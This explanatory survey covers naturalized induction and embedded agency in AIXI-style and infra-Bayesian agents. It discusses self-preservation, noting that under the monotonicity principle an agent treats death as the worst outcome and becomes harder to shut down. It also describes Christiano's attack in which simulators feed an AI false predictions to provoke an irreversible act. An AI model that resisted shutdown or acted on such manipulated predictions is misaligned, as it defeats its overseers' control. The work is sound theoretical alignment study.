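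This would be a problem for a machine, because programs move between kinds of hardware. A commenter raised the point about a person who keeps changing substrates while the computation stays the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bridge in terms of voltages takes 20 bits for each kind of chip, and a bridge in terms of the program takes 70 bits once. On its first chip, the agent favours the voltage bridge by 50 bits, which is practically certainty. It would therefore expect its experiences to end or change if its operators moved the program to different hardware. The program bridge becomes the simpler account only after the agent has run on four kinds of chip, when the voltage bridges total 80 bits. An agent that begins with this prior is likely to be wrong about its first migration, unless its designers favour the program bridge from the start.

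*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* questions the argument it presents, based on an intuition that implementation has a simple theory, meaning a short, general rule for when a physical structure carries out a given computation. With such a rule, the layers would not have to be spelled out one by one. But the post describes implementation as an unsolved technical problem, despite Kosoy and Appel's proposal. Anyone who wants to give an AI the belief that some physical system runs its program needs a solution, because the belief depends on what "runs" means. The post also mentions that a simple definition might exist but be impossible for any computer to apply. Under Solomonoff induction, such a bridge would be infinitely complex and have zero prior weight.

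## Agents that are given a description of their own program

An agent cannot tell from a complete physical description of its world which part of that world it is. The description lists the particles and the laws they follow, and it is the same for a robot as for the engineer repairing it. To predict its next camera image, the robot also has to know which of those particles make up its camera and how they produce pixels. This is the problem of self-location, and a revisable bridge hypothesis is one way to solve it.

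Kosoy and Appel object to the length of such a hypothesis. They think a rule connecting quantum fields to pixels probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics, so an agent that favours short hypotheses gets little help from its prior in finding the true one. They argue that before such an agent has any data, it finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because the rule connecting physics to its observations takes about the same number of bits in either case.

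Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent that has to act may learn a long bridge far more slowly than Solomonoff induction's errors would suggest. Those errors grow only in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis, so a defender of Solomonoff induction could say that even a long bridge is soon learned. But suppose an agent is rewarded only for typing the right password of *n* binary digits, and can try as often as it likes. The password takes *n* bits to describe, but the number of attempts grows as $2^n$. With 20 digits, the agent may need about a million attempts.

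If the text of the agent's program is given, one can look for where that program runs in a physical world, without having to start from pixels.

### Why a decision depends on self-location

Caspar Oesterheld argued in *Naturalized induction* (2017) that the two best-known theories of rational choice cannot evaluate an action until the agent has located itself. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If $o$ is what the agent has observed, $w$ a possible world and $U(w)$ the value of that world, it picks

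$$\arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid a, o)\, U(w).$$

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, so it replaces the conditional probability with the probability that $w$ would result if the agent intervened to do $a$. Both theories require the probability of each world given the agent's observations.

In Oesterheld's example, an agent starts with five equally likely worlds. After observing $o$, it rules out two worlds that contain no agents and a third in which no agent observes $o$, and gives the remaining two a probability of one half each. The only agent that observes $o$ takes action 1 in the first of these worlds and action 2 in the second. An evidential agent that prefers the first world takes action 1, because doing so shows that it is in that world.

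The agent could rule out three worlds only because it could tell which physical processes are agents observing $o$. This is easy in a world that contains only rocks, but Oesterheld gives two problems in which it is harder and the agent's choice depends on the answer.

In "One Button Per Agent", two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button adds 1 point and agent 2's subtracts 50. The deciding agent knows that agent 1 is an instance of itself. If it follows causal decision theory, it presses the button for the extra point when agent 2 is not also an instance of it, but refrains when agent 2 might be. If it follows evidential decision theory, it refrains in both cases if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated, because pressing is then evidence that both buttons are pressed, for a total of −49.

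"One Button Per World" poses a problem for evidential decision theory as well. Only one of two worlds is real, and each contains one agent with a button. Pressing it is worth 1 point in world 1 and −50 in world 2. If the agent in world 2 counts as an instance of the one deciding, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is worth −24.5 on average, so under both theories the agent doesn't press. If it does not count, nobody in world 2 observes what the deciding agent observes, so world 2 can't be the real one and under both theories the agent presses. The physics and the observations are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether a certain object in world 2 counts as running the agent's program.

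Oesterheld doubts that this question has a right answer, because he sees no way to test whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He considers a practical criterion, under which a process implements a program to the extent that its results match the program's output. He finds this unsatisfactory. The sorting methods merge sort and insertion sort return the same list for every input but work quite differently inside. He also thinks processes can match in output without having similar experiences.

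In his workaround, the agent stops looking for instances of itself. Instead, it adds a fictional, non-physical copy of itself, which he calls a logical zombie, to every world and reasons as if it were certainly that copy. It then affects the real world only through the correlation between the copy's choices and what happens there. One commenter replied that updateless decision theory, which Bensinger had left open as a way to do without bridges, already works like this. The drawback is that the agent never presses the button in "One Button Per World", even if world 2 obviously contains no instance of it. The workaround also doesn't help causal decision theory, because the fictional copy has no physical effects and every action would therefore look equally good.

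### The agent as bits on the environment's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the designers choose where the agent is. They write it as a string of bits into a known part of the world, and the rest of the world can read and change those bits.

Orseau and Ring embed the agent in its environment in two steps. In the first, called space embedding, the agent's current program proposes a program for the next step, and the environment returns the one the agent will actually have. This may be the proposal intact, an upgraded or damaged version, or nothing useful. The environment can also write information directly into the agent's memory, so the agent needs no separate channel for observations. An outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's program. In the second step, the environment runs it instead. They suggest picturing the environment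 as a Turing machine with several tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine uses it like any other working memory.

The best agent is then

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is what the designers write on the agent's tape, $\tilde l$ is the maximum number of bits they are willing to write, and $\pi_t$ is what the tape holds at step $t$. The function $u$ scores the tape's history between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The probability distribution $\rho$ is over the tape's possible next contents, given its contents so far.

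AIXI's formula has a $\max$ for every future cycle, whereas Orseau and Ring's has only one, at the front, over starting programs. $\rho$ determines everything after that choice. If an anvil crushes the agent's memory into scrap, $\rho$ gives a high probability to the memory being scrap at the next step, and $V$ reflects this.

One of their examples is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and the agent scores 1 for every step on which the heart is intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers compare three starting patterns of the permitted size. On average over the worlds they think possible, a bare heart survives for 40 steps, a heart behind a wall for 300, and a heart with a detector that moves it out of the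 way for 900. If every step counts equally, the formula selects the heart with the detector. That pattern need not contain anything that amounts to the belief "I am made of cells".

The designers' formula contains the knowledge of embodiment, and the agent has that knowledge only if it is useful. Orseau and Ring recommend treating $\rho$ as a universal prior biased with all the relevant knowledge that people have, and they note that the program the formula selects need not contain $u$ or $\gamma$. In their view, only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, since the environment computes every later "choice" by the agent. The agent reasons about itself to whatever extent is best for its world, which may be not at all.

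This turns the question of innate or learned knowledge into one about how to use a limited number of bits. A description of the agent's hardware takes up part of the allowance $\tilde l$. The best program would leave out facts the agent could find safely and quickly, and use the space for something else, but it would include them if the agent would probably destroy itself first. The formula gives the right answer only to someone who knows $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe we live in. They also give no method for finding the best program.

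They also prove that no program is best in every environment. If the environment can read the agent's code, for any program there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other program 1. Another difficulty is that the agent's boundary is clear only at the first step. After that, the pattern may spread or drift away from its original cells, and $\pi_t$ is just the part of the world that the designers chose to score. Kosoy, who regards the paper as an earlier attempt at the problem she works on, says only that there were problems with its solution and that it "did not really take off".

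### A theory for agents smaller than their world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have the agent itself search for where its program runs in the universe. The agent knows its own source code and considers hypotheses that describe the whole universe from outside. For each hypothesis, it works out whether that universe runs its code and on what inputs. Kosoy explained the idea in plain terms to podcast host Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

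The first half of the name comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory she and Appel developed for non-realizable learning problems. An agent inside the universe always faces such a problem, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a newer introduction to the theory, also starts with agents whose initial hypotheses cannot include their true environment.

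An ordinary Bayesian gives every event a single probability. An infra-Bayesian agent may have a whole set of probability distributions and no view about which of them is right, which is called imprecise, or Knightian, uncertainty. It judges each option by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of its server failing tonight is between 5 and 40 per cent. Making a backup means a loss of 3, and a failure without one means a loss of 10. Without a backup, the worst expected loss is 4, so the agent makes one. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 22.5 per cent, would expect to lose 2.25 without a backup and would not make one.

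Averaging over the set would therefore give a different agent, and Kosoy told Filan that this agent could fail to learn some rules. Her example is a sequence of bits in which the even ones follow a rule and the odd ones follow no rule the agent knows. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin flips. If they are not, the mismatch can keep the agent from ever learning the rule for the even bits. An agent that keeps a set of possibilities for the odd bits, without averaging over them, avoids this problem.

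### When a universe runs a program

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a joint belief, written $\Theta$, about the physical state of the universe, $x$, and a table, $y$, that lists the output of every program. The hypothesis can describe the physical state in any terms, and it does not need to include a sensor or camera. The agent does not know most of the outputs in the table, just as a person does not know the thousandth digit of pi.

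Kosoy and Appel then need to define when a universe runs a program. Informally, they say it does if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. An operation called the bridge transform extracts this information from a hypothesis.

In a toy example, the universe has two programs, P and Q, that each output 0 or 1, and its only physical object is a lamp.

| P's output | Q's output | Lamp |
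|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | on |

The agent has Knightian uncertainty about both outputs, so $\Theta$ contains every distribution over these four rows. The lamp changes when P's output changes, but nothing depends on Q's output. This universe therefore runs P, and nothing in it shows that it runs Q.

The bridge transform gives the same answer. It assigns to each case a set $\alpha$ of output tables that the physical state does not distinguish. The set must include the true table $y$ and pass a test. No matter how we replace $y$ with other tables, $\Theta$ must still allow the result after we discard the cases that fall outside $\alpha$. (For this purpose, $\Theta$ also allows weights that add up to less than 1.) Suppose the lamp is on. The set "P outputs 1, Q outputs either" passes, because switching Q's output gives another row of the table. A set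 that also included "P outputs 0" would fail, because it would allow a universe in which P outputs 0 and the lamp is on, and the table has no such row. The largest set that passes therefore fixes P's output and leaves Q's open.

Running a program can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and 0.2 if P outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", for a total of 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two outputs, this overlap is the highest probability one can assign to the program not running. The universe therefore runs P with a probability of at least 0.7.

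### Why one probability per event is not enough

A commenter asked Kosoy whether ordinary probability theory would be enough. She answered that applying the transform to Bayesian hypotheses implies that more or less all programs are always running. An agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program only if it has Knightian uncertainty about the program's result. If it asks whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes, because it already knows the result.

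In the lamp example, suppose a Bayesian agent gives each row of the table a probability of 25 per cent and tries to leave Q's output open when the lamp is on. The test allows Q's output to be switched from 0 to 1 in those cases. This moves 25 per cent from the third row to the fourth, which now holds 50 per cent, and the test fails because the hypothesis allows that row only 25 per cent. The agent can keep all of its probability only if it lets the physical state fix Q's output as well as P's, so Q counts as running even though it has no effect on anything. Under Knightian uncertainty, the same switch does not make the test fail, because the hypothesis never set a limit on the fourth row.

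### How the agent finds itself and acts

The agent's own program is a function G that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Kosoy's example in Filan is a room that may be red. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see red, the agent supposes first that G, given a history in which it sees a red room, returns "raise the left hand", and then that G returns "raise the right hand". If the hypothesis describes a different universe in each case, then the universe runs G on this input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. If the universe is the same in both cases, the agent does not see red in it.

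The agent is given its source code and infers the physics, whether its program runs, and what inputs it receives. Kosoy points out that computer science has long had a technique, called quining, by which a program can obtain its own text. The form of the agent's hypotheses already allows for the possibility that some physical system runs this program, and for the possibility that none does. The agent can more or less ignore a universe that doesn't contain it, because its decisions make no difference there.

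The agent cannot ask which of several identical machines it runs on. The theory doesn't count copies that receive the same inputs. Kosoy defends this with a series of cases: two servers in separate rooms, two servers side by side, and one server that computes every byte twice to protect against cosmic rays. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one.

The agent evaluates a policy by supposing that G follows it and finding the worst expected loss that is still possible. It does this only for histories that the universe has run from the beginning, without gaps. If someone starts a copy with false memories, the agent does not treat that copy's decisions as its own. Without this restriction, the agent could never trust its memory or learn from it.

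An agent of this kind can predict its own destruction. After an anvil crushes its computer, the universe looks the same whatever G would have output, so nothing shows that G is still running.

Kosoy and Appel claim a similar advantage when someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. A Cartesian agent can add the clause "when all the pixels go black, the laws of physics change" to its hypothesis using few extra bits, because an all-black picture is a simple observation. Described physically, the same event is a complicated change in one unimportant object, so the clause would take a great many bits.

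Kosoy and Appel also hope for some protection against an attack first described by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Intelligent beings in a hypothetical universe with simple laws might simulate one of our powerful AIs and write its percepts somewhere that is easy to describe. The bridge, the rule that locates the AI's percepts in the universe, might then be a hundred bits shorter, and a Cartesian AI would think it $2^{100}$ times more likely that it was in the simulation. The simulators could wait for the right moment and feed it a false prediction that leads it to do something irreversible. A physicalist agent's hypotheses carry no complexity penalty for a bridge, so the simulators lose that advantage, though Kosoy and Appel accept that the attack remains possible. They had not yet proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one.

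### The monotonicity problem

In the lamp universe, the agent could be sure that P was running but not that Q wasn't. The bridge transform never rules a program out, because a finer description of the same universe might show that program running in some detail that the coarser description left out.

It follows that the agent cannot effectively want a program not to run. It plans for the worst case, and for a program it dislikes, the worst case is always that the program is running somewhere, whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the agent's loss never rise when more programs run. They call this the monotonicity principle. In the simplest example, the agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one, and its losses must satisfy

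$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both}).$$

Under this principle, death is the worst possible outcome for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, and an additional copy of itself is never bad. For an agent that cares about the world, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything. People do not seem to be like this, since they can imagine worlds they think would be worse than no world at all. The principle would lead the agent to avoid anvils, but Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the same preference makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down.

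They list four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. First, humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case we need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physical universe. Second, the formalism may be wrong, although the only easy repair they know of spoils the way it handles finer descriptions. Third, people who seem to prefer death to some fates may do so because no agent can be certain what its own death will be like, and a small probability of an afterlife makes death look better than the worst case. Fourth, one could accept the principle and its odd consequences. They add that an AI that learned a user's goals and pursued them under this restriction would probably go wrong only in rare situations, such as a choice between the end of everything and something worse.

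About a year later, Kosoy still called this the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had found no new problems, had made little progress on the open ones, and still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

### Other objections

The theory also applies to Oesterheld's sorting methods, though he might not accept the result. If a hypothesis includes the fact that merge sort and insertion sort always return the same list, any universe that reveals the output of one also reveals the output of the other. A computer that runs merge sort therefore counts as producing insertion sort's result too. The transform can distinguish the two only through programs that represent their intermediate steps.

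His more basic doubt was whether there is any fact about what a physical process computes. Kosoy and Appel admit that their definition seems at first to make the matter subjective, because whatever the agent's hypothesis asserts about programs counts as physically present. But they think it may be less subjective than it looks. The agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the hypothesis, the universe contains that information, and another agent that knew this would have to agree. They leave the formal version of this argument to future work.

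The agent's values must also be about computations. Kosoy accepts that such an agent does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it, so one that wanted paperclips would value simulated ones equally. She told Filan that one can find this objectionable, or find it liberating, since it removes the puzzle of how a thing in a simulation differs from one outside it.

Few people have been able to check any of this. Readers of the original post complained about how much mathematics it contained. David Matolcsi, who wrote a detailed critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, reported Kosoy as saying that only three people in the world fully understood the posts that set out the theory. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of those posts, now carries a note advising newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because its notation is obsolete.

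### Whether a Cartesian agent would get there anyway

Xia, in Bensinger's dialogue, expected AIXI to find a physicalist reasoner among its hypotheses and come to rely on it. Kosoy and Appel give a further reason to doubt this. A physicalist hypothesis, translated into predictions about percepts, has to contain the agent's source code, because the agent looks for that code in the universe. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code. A computable agent does, but they argue that a highly intelligent one needs a long program. The hypothesis is then long too, so its prior weight is small and the agent needs a lot of data to learn it. Conversely, an intelligent physicalist agent gives a small prior weight to the hypothesis that it stands outside the world.

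Kosoy was less sure when she spoke to Filan. An agent with access to a computer might find that the computer can run a short version of the agent's own program. The agent could then refer to itself in a few bits by pointing to that version. Her toy example is AIXI with a computer powerful enough to run AIXI. She concluded that some Cartesian agents may discover physicalism on their own, although an agent that starts out physicalist would still have some advantages. If so, an agent that starts without a description of its program may still be able to believe that it is physical, and supplying the description would mainly save time.

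## The case for learning it from observation

Hutter does not believe that AIXI would drop an anvil on itself. Cole Wyeth, a University of Waterloo researcher who works with him on AIXI, reports that Hutter's reason has always been that dualism does people no harm in practice. People have believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and have mostly got along fine. To stay alive, a person has to learn that falls and fires are dangerous, and can do so while holding a false theory of the mind.

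Commenters answered that people had other protection, such as pain, which works whatever a person believes about souls. One suggested that belief in souls had been dangerous. Early Christians, they said, had to declare suicide a sin because a quick death after baptism looked like an easy way into heaven. Wyeth replied that AIXI does not believe in heaven, since it treats the end of its percepts as zero reward forever. But he conceded that it is unclear whether AIXI would expect its percepts to end if its body were destroyed, though he thought it would under some conditions.

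The comparison with people does not answer Bensinger's question. A person who believes in souls can change their mind after seeing what a head injury does, but observation cannot change AIXI's dualism because it is part of AIXI's definition.

A commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with Hutter summarized a second argument of Hutter's. An agent with a camera sees itself act, just as someone writing a note sees the hand, the pen and the words. AIXI does not predict its own actions, but it does predict what its camera will show, and that includes its arm. So it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its actions. Most of what an agent needs to know about its body concerns the rest of the hardware, such as how far it can reach, how much weight it can carry and what drains its battery.

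### A self-model as one more thing to learn

The LessWrong commenter V_V made the case in general terms, without relying on AIXI. An intelligent agent looks for a model of its surroundings that explains its observations and predicts how to reach its goals. If a model that includes the agent does this better, a capable learner will end up with such a model without being given a special category for itself. V_V doubted that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalistic agents was fundamental. People start out as intuitive dualists and revise their view when they see enough evidence. Even those who say they believe in supernatural souls know that drugs and brain injuries affect thinking, and they act on that knowledge.

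V_V attached two conditions: the agent must be smart enough, and it must be able to learn without accidentally destroying itself. Bensinger agreed that what matters in the end is how the agent behaves, and he saw no need to abandon Solomonoff induction if some crude fix made the agent's false picture of itself harmless. But he doubted that a single fix would be enough, because an agent needs to know more about the physical conditions of its thinking than when it will die.

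An AIXI researcher whose comments Bensinger posted anonymously thought that AIXI could already handle most of these conditions. The researcher saw no real difference between having no more percepts and receiving a black picture with the same low reward forever, and AIXI can consider the second possibility. It can also consider changes to its own chip. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, a fault makes the action "left arm" move the right arm. This is just another computable environment, in which the effects of actions change at that cycle. AIXI will think that it chose the left arm, see the right arm move, and adjust. It will not fully understand its own workings, but the researcher suspected that no agent can.

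AIXI might even find its own computer by experiment. Another commenter under the dialogue imagined that AIXI notices a large machine, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own actions. It could then suspect that BRAIN's outputs are what really move things in the world. It could test this by making a trivial change to BRAIN at an unimportant moment. Dropping an anvil on BRAIN would also test it, but would do AIXI enormous harm if the suspicion is correct. An agent that considers the possible harm from an experiment would choose the trivial change, provided it already gives the suspicion some weight.

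In the same discussion, itaibn0 proposed an agent that runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever something destroys one machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. After a few losses, it has good evidence that the same would happen with any machine of this sort, including the last one. A hypothesis that exempted the last machine would take extra bits to describe, so simplicity no longer favours the wrong theory, as it did in Bensinger's argument about programs M and N, where the accurate theory of the anvil was the longer one. Someone asked why the agent should care about a blank picture from New York. Itaibn0 answered that if losing machines did not make the agent's goals harder to reach, even a naturalized agent would have no reason to care.

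Soares had offered a game as a counterexample to this optimism. A box holds ten prizes and normally gives out one. To take all ten, an agent must crack the box open with a very long computation, but the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI could not foresee this, because it does not understand that its thinking runs on hardware. Wyeth disagrees in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025). He writes that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn that long ones produce heat, just as it learns any other regularity.

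He then changes the game so that the heat does cause trouble by disturbing the agent's own processor, which makes the agent take actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict these actions, because it plans its actions and does not predict them.

### Actions the agent would not have chosen

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether interfering with AIXI's hardware could teach it that its thinking is physical. They eventually found that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The definitions agree when AIXI is *on policy*, meaning that it would have chosen every action in its history, but differ when it is *off policy* because something has made it act otherwise.

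The usual definition leaves this case open. Write $V^\pi_\xi$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under AIXI's beliefs $\xi$, with later rewards possibly counting for less. AIXI is then the best policy:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} := \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi.$$

This formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced. If AIXI always turns left at the first junction, the formula doesn't determine what it does after a right turn, because its behavior there doesn't affect its expected reward.

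The obvious way to fill the gap is to have AIXI update its beliefs on the history so far and choose the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes affect the position in the game but aren't evidence about its rules. If an electrode in AIXI's processor makes it act badly, this naive version will treat the bad actions like the friend's mistakes. Wyeth calls such interference action corruption.

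In the other version, which he and Hutter devised, AIXI works out what it would have done. It starts from the first cycle and computes the action its policy would have chosen. Then it takes the percept that actually followed, computes its second choice, and continues to the present. If $e$ is the string of percepts, the recomputed actions are

$$a^*(e)_t := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\, e_{<t}\big),$$

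where the subscript $<t$ means "everything before cycle $t$". AIXI's next action is the one it would choose after this reconstructed history:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}_{\text{off}}(a_{<t}\,e_{<t}) := \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\, e_{<t}\big).$$

This version ignores the actions $a$ that really left the processor, which appear on the left of this equation but not on the right. It can still find out what its body did, because its camera shows the arm moving. The recomputation multiplies the running time of an approximation by roughly the number of cycles so far, but does not make the problem any less computable. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth calls this version hardened AIXI, after the way engineers harden electronics against radiation.

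Wyeth suspects that people resemble the hardened version more than the naive one. We hear our own words and see our hands grasp things, but these are percepts, and it is hard to say what else we remember of our actions. The true action might be the conscious decision, but psychologists have found that they can predict such decisions before the person is aware of making them. Perhaps we remember only what we observed ourselves do and reconstruct the decisions when we look back. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

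### The engineers' magnet

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for pressing a green button on its left and nothing for pressing a red one on its right. Its camera shows both its arm and its surroundings. Sometimes an engineer holds a magnet against the processor, which changes the command "left" to "right" before the robot records it. When this happens, the robot chooses left, but it records "right" and its arm presses the red button.

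It matters that the magnet acts on the processor, because the two versions of AIXI differ when the interference also changes the record. If the magnet acted on the arm's motor instead, the record would still contain "left", and both versions would notice that the arm had not moved left. The anonymous researcher had this motor case in mind with the fault at cycle 718.

Let the robot weigh two hypotheses, with invented numbers. Under the first, the arm goes where the action directs it, apart from a random slip in one case out of ten. Under the second, the same holds except when a magnet touches the processor, and then the arm goes the opposite way nine times out of ten. The second takes 10 more bits to write down, so it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Each trial with the magnet then has the following effect:

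| | Action the robot reasons from | Arm in the picture | Odds of the magnet hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive version | right, as recorded | right | divided by 9 |
| Hardened version | left, as recomputed | right | multiplied by 9 |

After four trials, the hardened robot favours the magnet hypothesis by about six to one, while the naive robot puts the odds against it at nearly seven million to one. The naive robot saw the same pictures but took them as evidence that magnets are harmless, because the arm's movement matched the recorded command each time.

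When the hardened robot sees the magnet, it now uses what it has learned and chooses the command "right", and the arm presses the green button. If the engineer brings a stronger magnet that sends the arm left or right at random, no command will help. The robot then expects only 0.5 points per press beside the magnet and 0.9 elsewhere, so it will give up as much as 0.4 points per press to work elsewhere. The naive robot still expects 0.9 beside the magnet. Wyeth gives a similar example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, of a robot cleaning up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips the robot's bits and makes it misbehave, and a naive AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

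### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proves that what the hardened robot does with the magnet holds in general. Let $a_t$ be the action a policy chooses and $a'_t$ the action that is actually carried out. A function $f$ gives the probability of each $a'_t$, and it may depend on the chosen action, on earlier actual actions and on earlier percepts. In the example, $f$ swaps left and right whenever the camera has just shown a magnet on the processor. The *corrupted policy* $f \circ \pi$ is what an onlooker would see the agent do:

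$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}e_{<t}) := \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}\,a_t,\, e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'_{<t}e_{<t}).$$

The sum runs over everything the agent might have chosen and multiplies the probability of each choice by the probability that $f$ turns it into $a'_t$.

One can also count the corruption as part of the world. Let $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ be the probability that the environment $\mu$ returns the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when it receives the actions $a_{1:t}$. The *extended environment* $\mu_f$ takes the chosen actions, corrupts them, and passes the result to $\mu$:

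$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a_i,\, e_{<i}).$$

If $\mu$ is the room with the two buttons, $\mu_f$ is a room with the same buttons in which arms malfunction near magnets. $\mu_f$ is an ordinary environment in which nothing interferes with the agent, and it is in AIXI's hypothesis class if $\mu$ and $f$ are computable.

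Write $\mu^\pi$ for the probabilities of complete histories when policy $\pi$ meets environment $\mu$. The theorem is

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{\text{AIXI}}_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}e_{1:t}) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}\big(a^*(e)_{1:t}\,e_{1:t}\big).$$

On the left, hardened AIXI acts in the real room while something corrupts its actions, and on the right, ordinary AIXI acts in the extended room without interference. Each string of percepts has the same probability in both cases, and since rewards are part of the percepts, the expected reward is also the same.

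The proof starts with the probability of one history on the left-hand side. This is $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})$ times the probability, at each cycle, that the corrupted policy produces $a'_i$. The probability for each cycle is a sum over the actions the policy could have chosen. Hardened AIXI is deterministic and ignores the actual actions, so the percepts determine its choice, $a^*(e)_i$, and each sum reduces to the single term $f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\,a^*(e)_i,\, e_{<i})$. Summing over all strings of actual actions gives the definition of $\mu_f$, with $a^*(e)$ as the chosen actions. Ordinary AIXI would choose these same actions in $\mu_f$, so the result is the right-hand side. The proof would fail for the naive version, because its choices depend on the corrupted actions in its record.

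Wyeth interprets the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals with computable action corruption optimally, in the sense that it does as well as AIXI would in an environment that had the corruption built into its rules. AIXI makes the best choices given its prior, but it may do badly in a particular environment. Leike and Hutter mention in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there are computable environments in which AIXI's choices never become close to the best possible. The theorem also assumes that the agent has its true percepts and recomputes its past choices correctly, so it does not resolve Bensinger's doubt that schooling would work for memory.

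### From the magnet to the anvil

The argument that hardened AIXI would avoid anvils is informal and goes beyond the theorem. It requires engineers to show the agent plenty of data about the outside world, and to tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting damage, before they give it powerful limbs. The interference follows the laws of physics. As the agent learns those laws, it should shift its weight towards extended environments in which $\mu$ is the physics of the world and $f$ is the physics of its processor. Once a hypothesis contains the physics, describing how magnets, heat and electric currents disturb a processor takes few additional bits. The same physics implies that a falling anvil would corrupt every later action, possibly with zero reward forever, so the agent would strongly prefer to avoid it.

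Supervised tampering answers Bensinger better than the appeal to human history does. He assumed that no observation before the first anvil could distinguish program M from program N. But a program that leaves out the physics of the processor makes wrong predictions during the tampering, before any anvil falls. The engineers also don't need the punishments that Bensinger objected to, because the agent loses points whenever its arm goes the wrong way.

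The step from small disturbances to total destruction is unproved, because nobody has shown that the simplest explanation of the tampering also covers anvils. The known results about AIXI's learning don't cover this step either. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, and a sensible agent never drops the anvil. Wyeth also restricts the argument to a very good physical approximation of AIXI, and a weaker one might fail to find the right hypothesis.

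### An agent that concludes its choices don't matter

Learning physics could also leave an agent worse off. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano imagines an approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box, with one wire bringing percepts in and another sending actions out. Two programs predict its percepts perfectly. In Model 1, the agent's actions set the signal on the outgoing wire, and physics determines everything else. In Model 2, physics determines everything, including the signal the agent's computer sends on that wire, and the program ignores the actions it receives as input. Christiano supposes that Model 1 needs about 10,000 bits to connect the actions to the wire. Model 2 doesn't need those bits, so it gets nearly all the weight.

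In Model 2, the agent's actions have no effect, so its behaviour would depend on whichever remaining programs do give them one. The simplest of these may be absurd. Christiano's deliberately silly example is a program that ignores the agent's actions unless it outputs a certain string of 19 binary digits, which earns it a large reward. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and move on to the next one. Christiano considered this both more likely and worse than the anvil problem.

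Wyeth replied under the post that AIXI's definition treats actions as free, so the objection applies mainly when something can corrupt the actions or when the agent has to predict them like any other data. He thinks an agent with complete control of its actions would ignore the possibility that the environment computes them, because that possibility doesn't affect which action looks best.

Wyeth has another answer for hardened AIXI, whose actions can be corrupted. Model 2 has to work out from physics what the agent's computer will do, which is very hard because no program in AIXI's hypothesis class can run AIXI. Model 1 receives the recomputed action, which is exactly right whenever nobody is tampering. If each action is one binary digit, the camera shows which one was carried out, and Model 2 can do no better than guess, then Model 1 gains one bit per cycle and makes up its 10,000-bit disadvantage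 in 10,000 cycles. During tampering, physics is the better guide to what the arm will do. The agent should therefore come to combine the two, relying on physics while the magnet is there and on its own choices the rest of the time.

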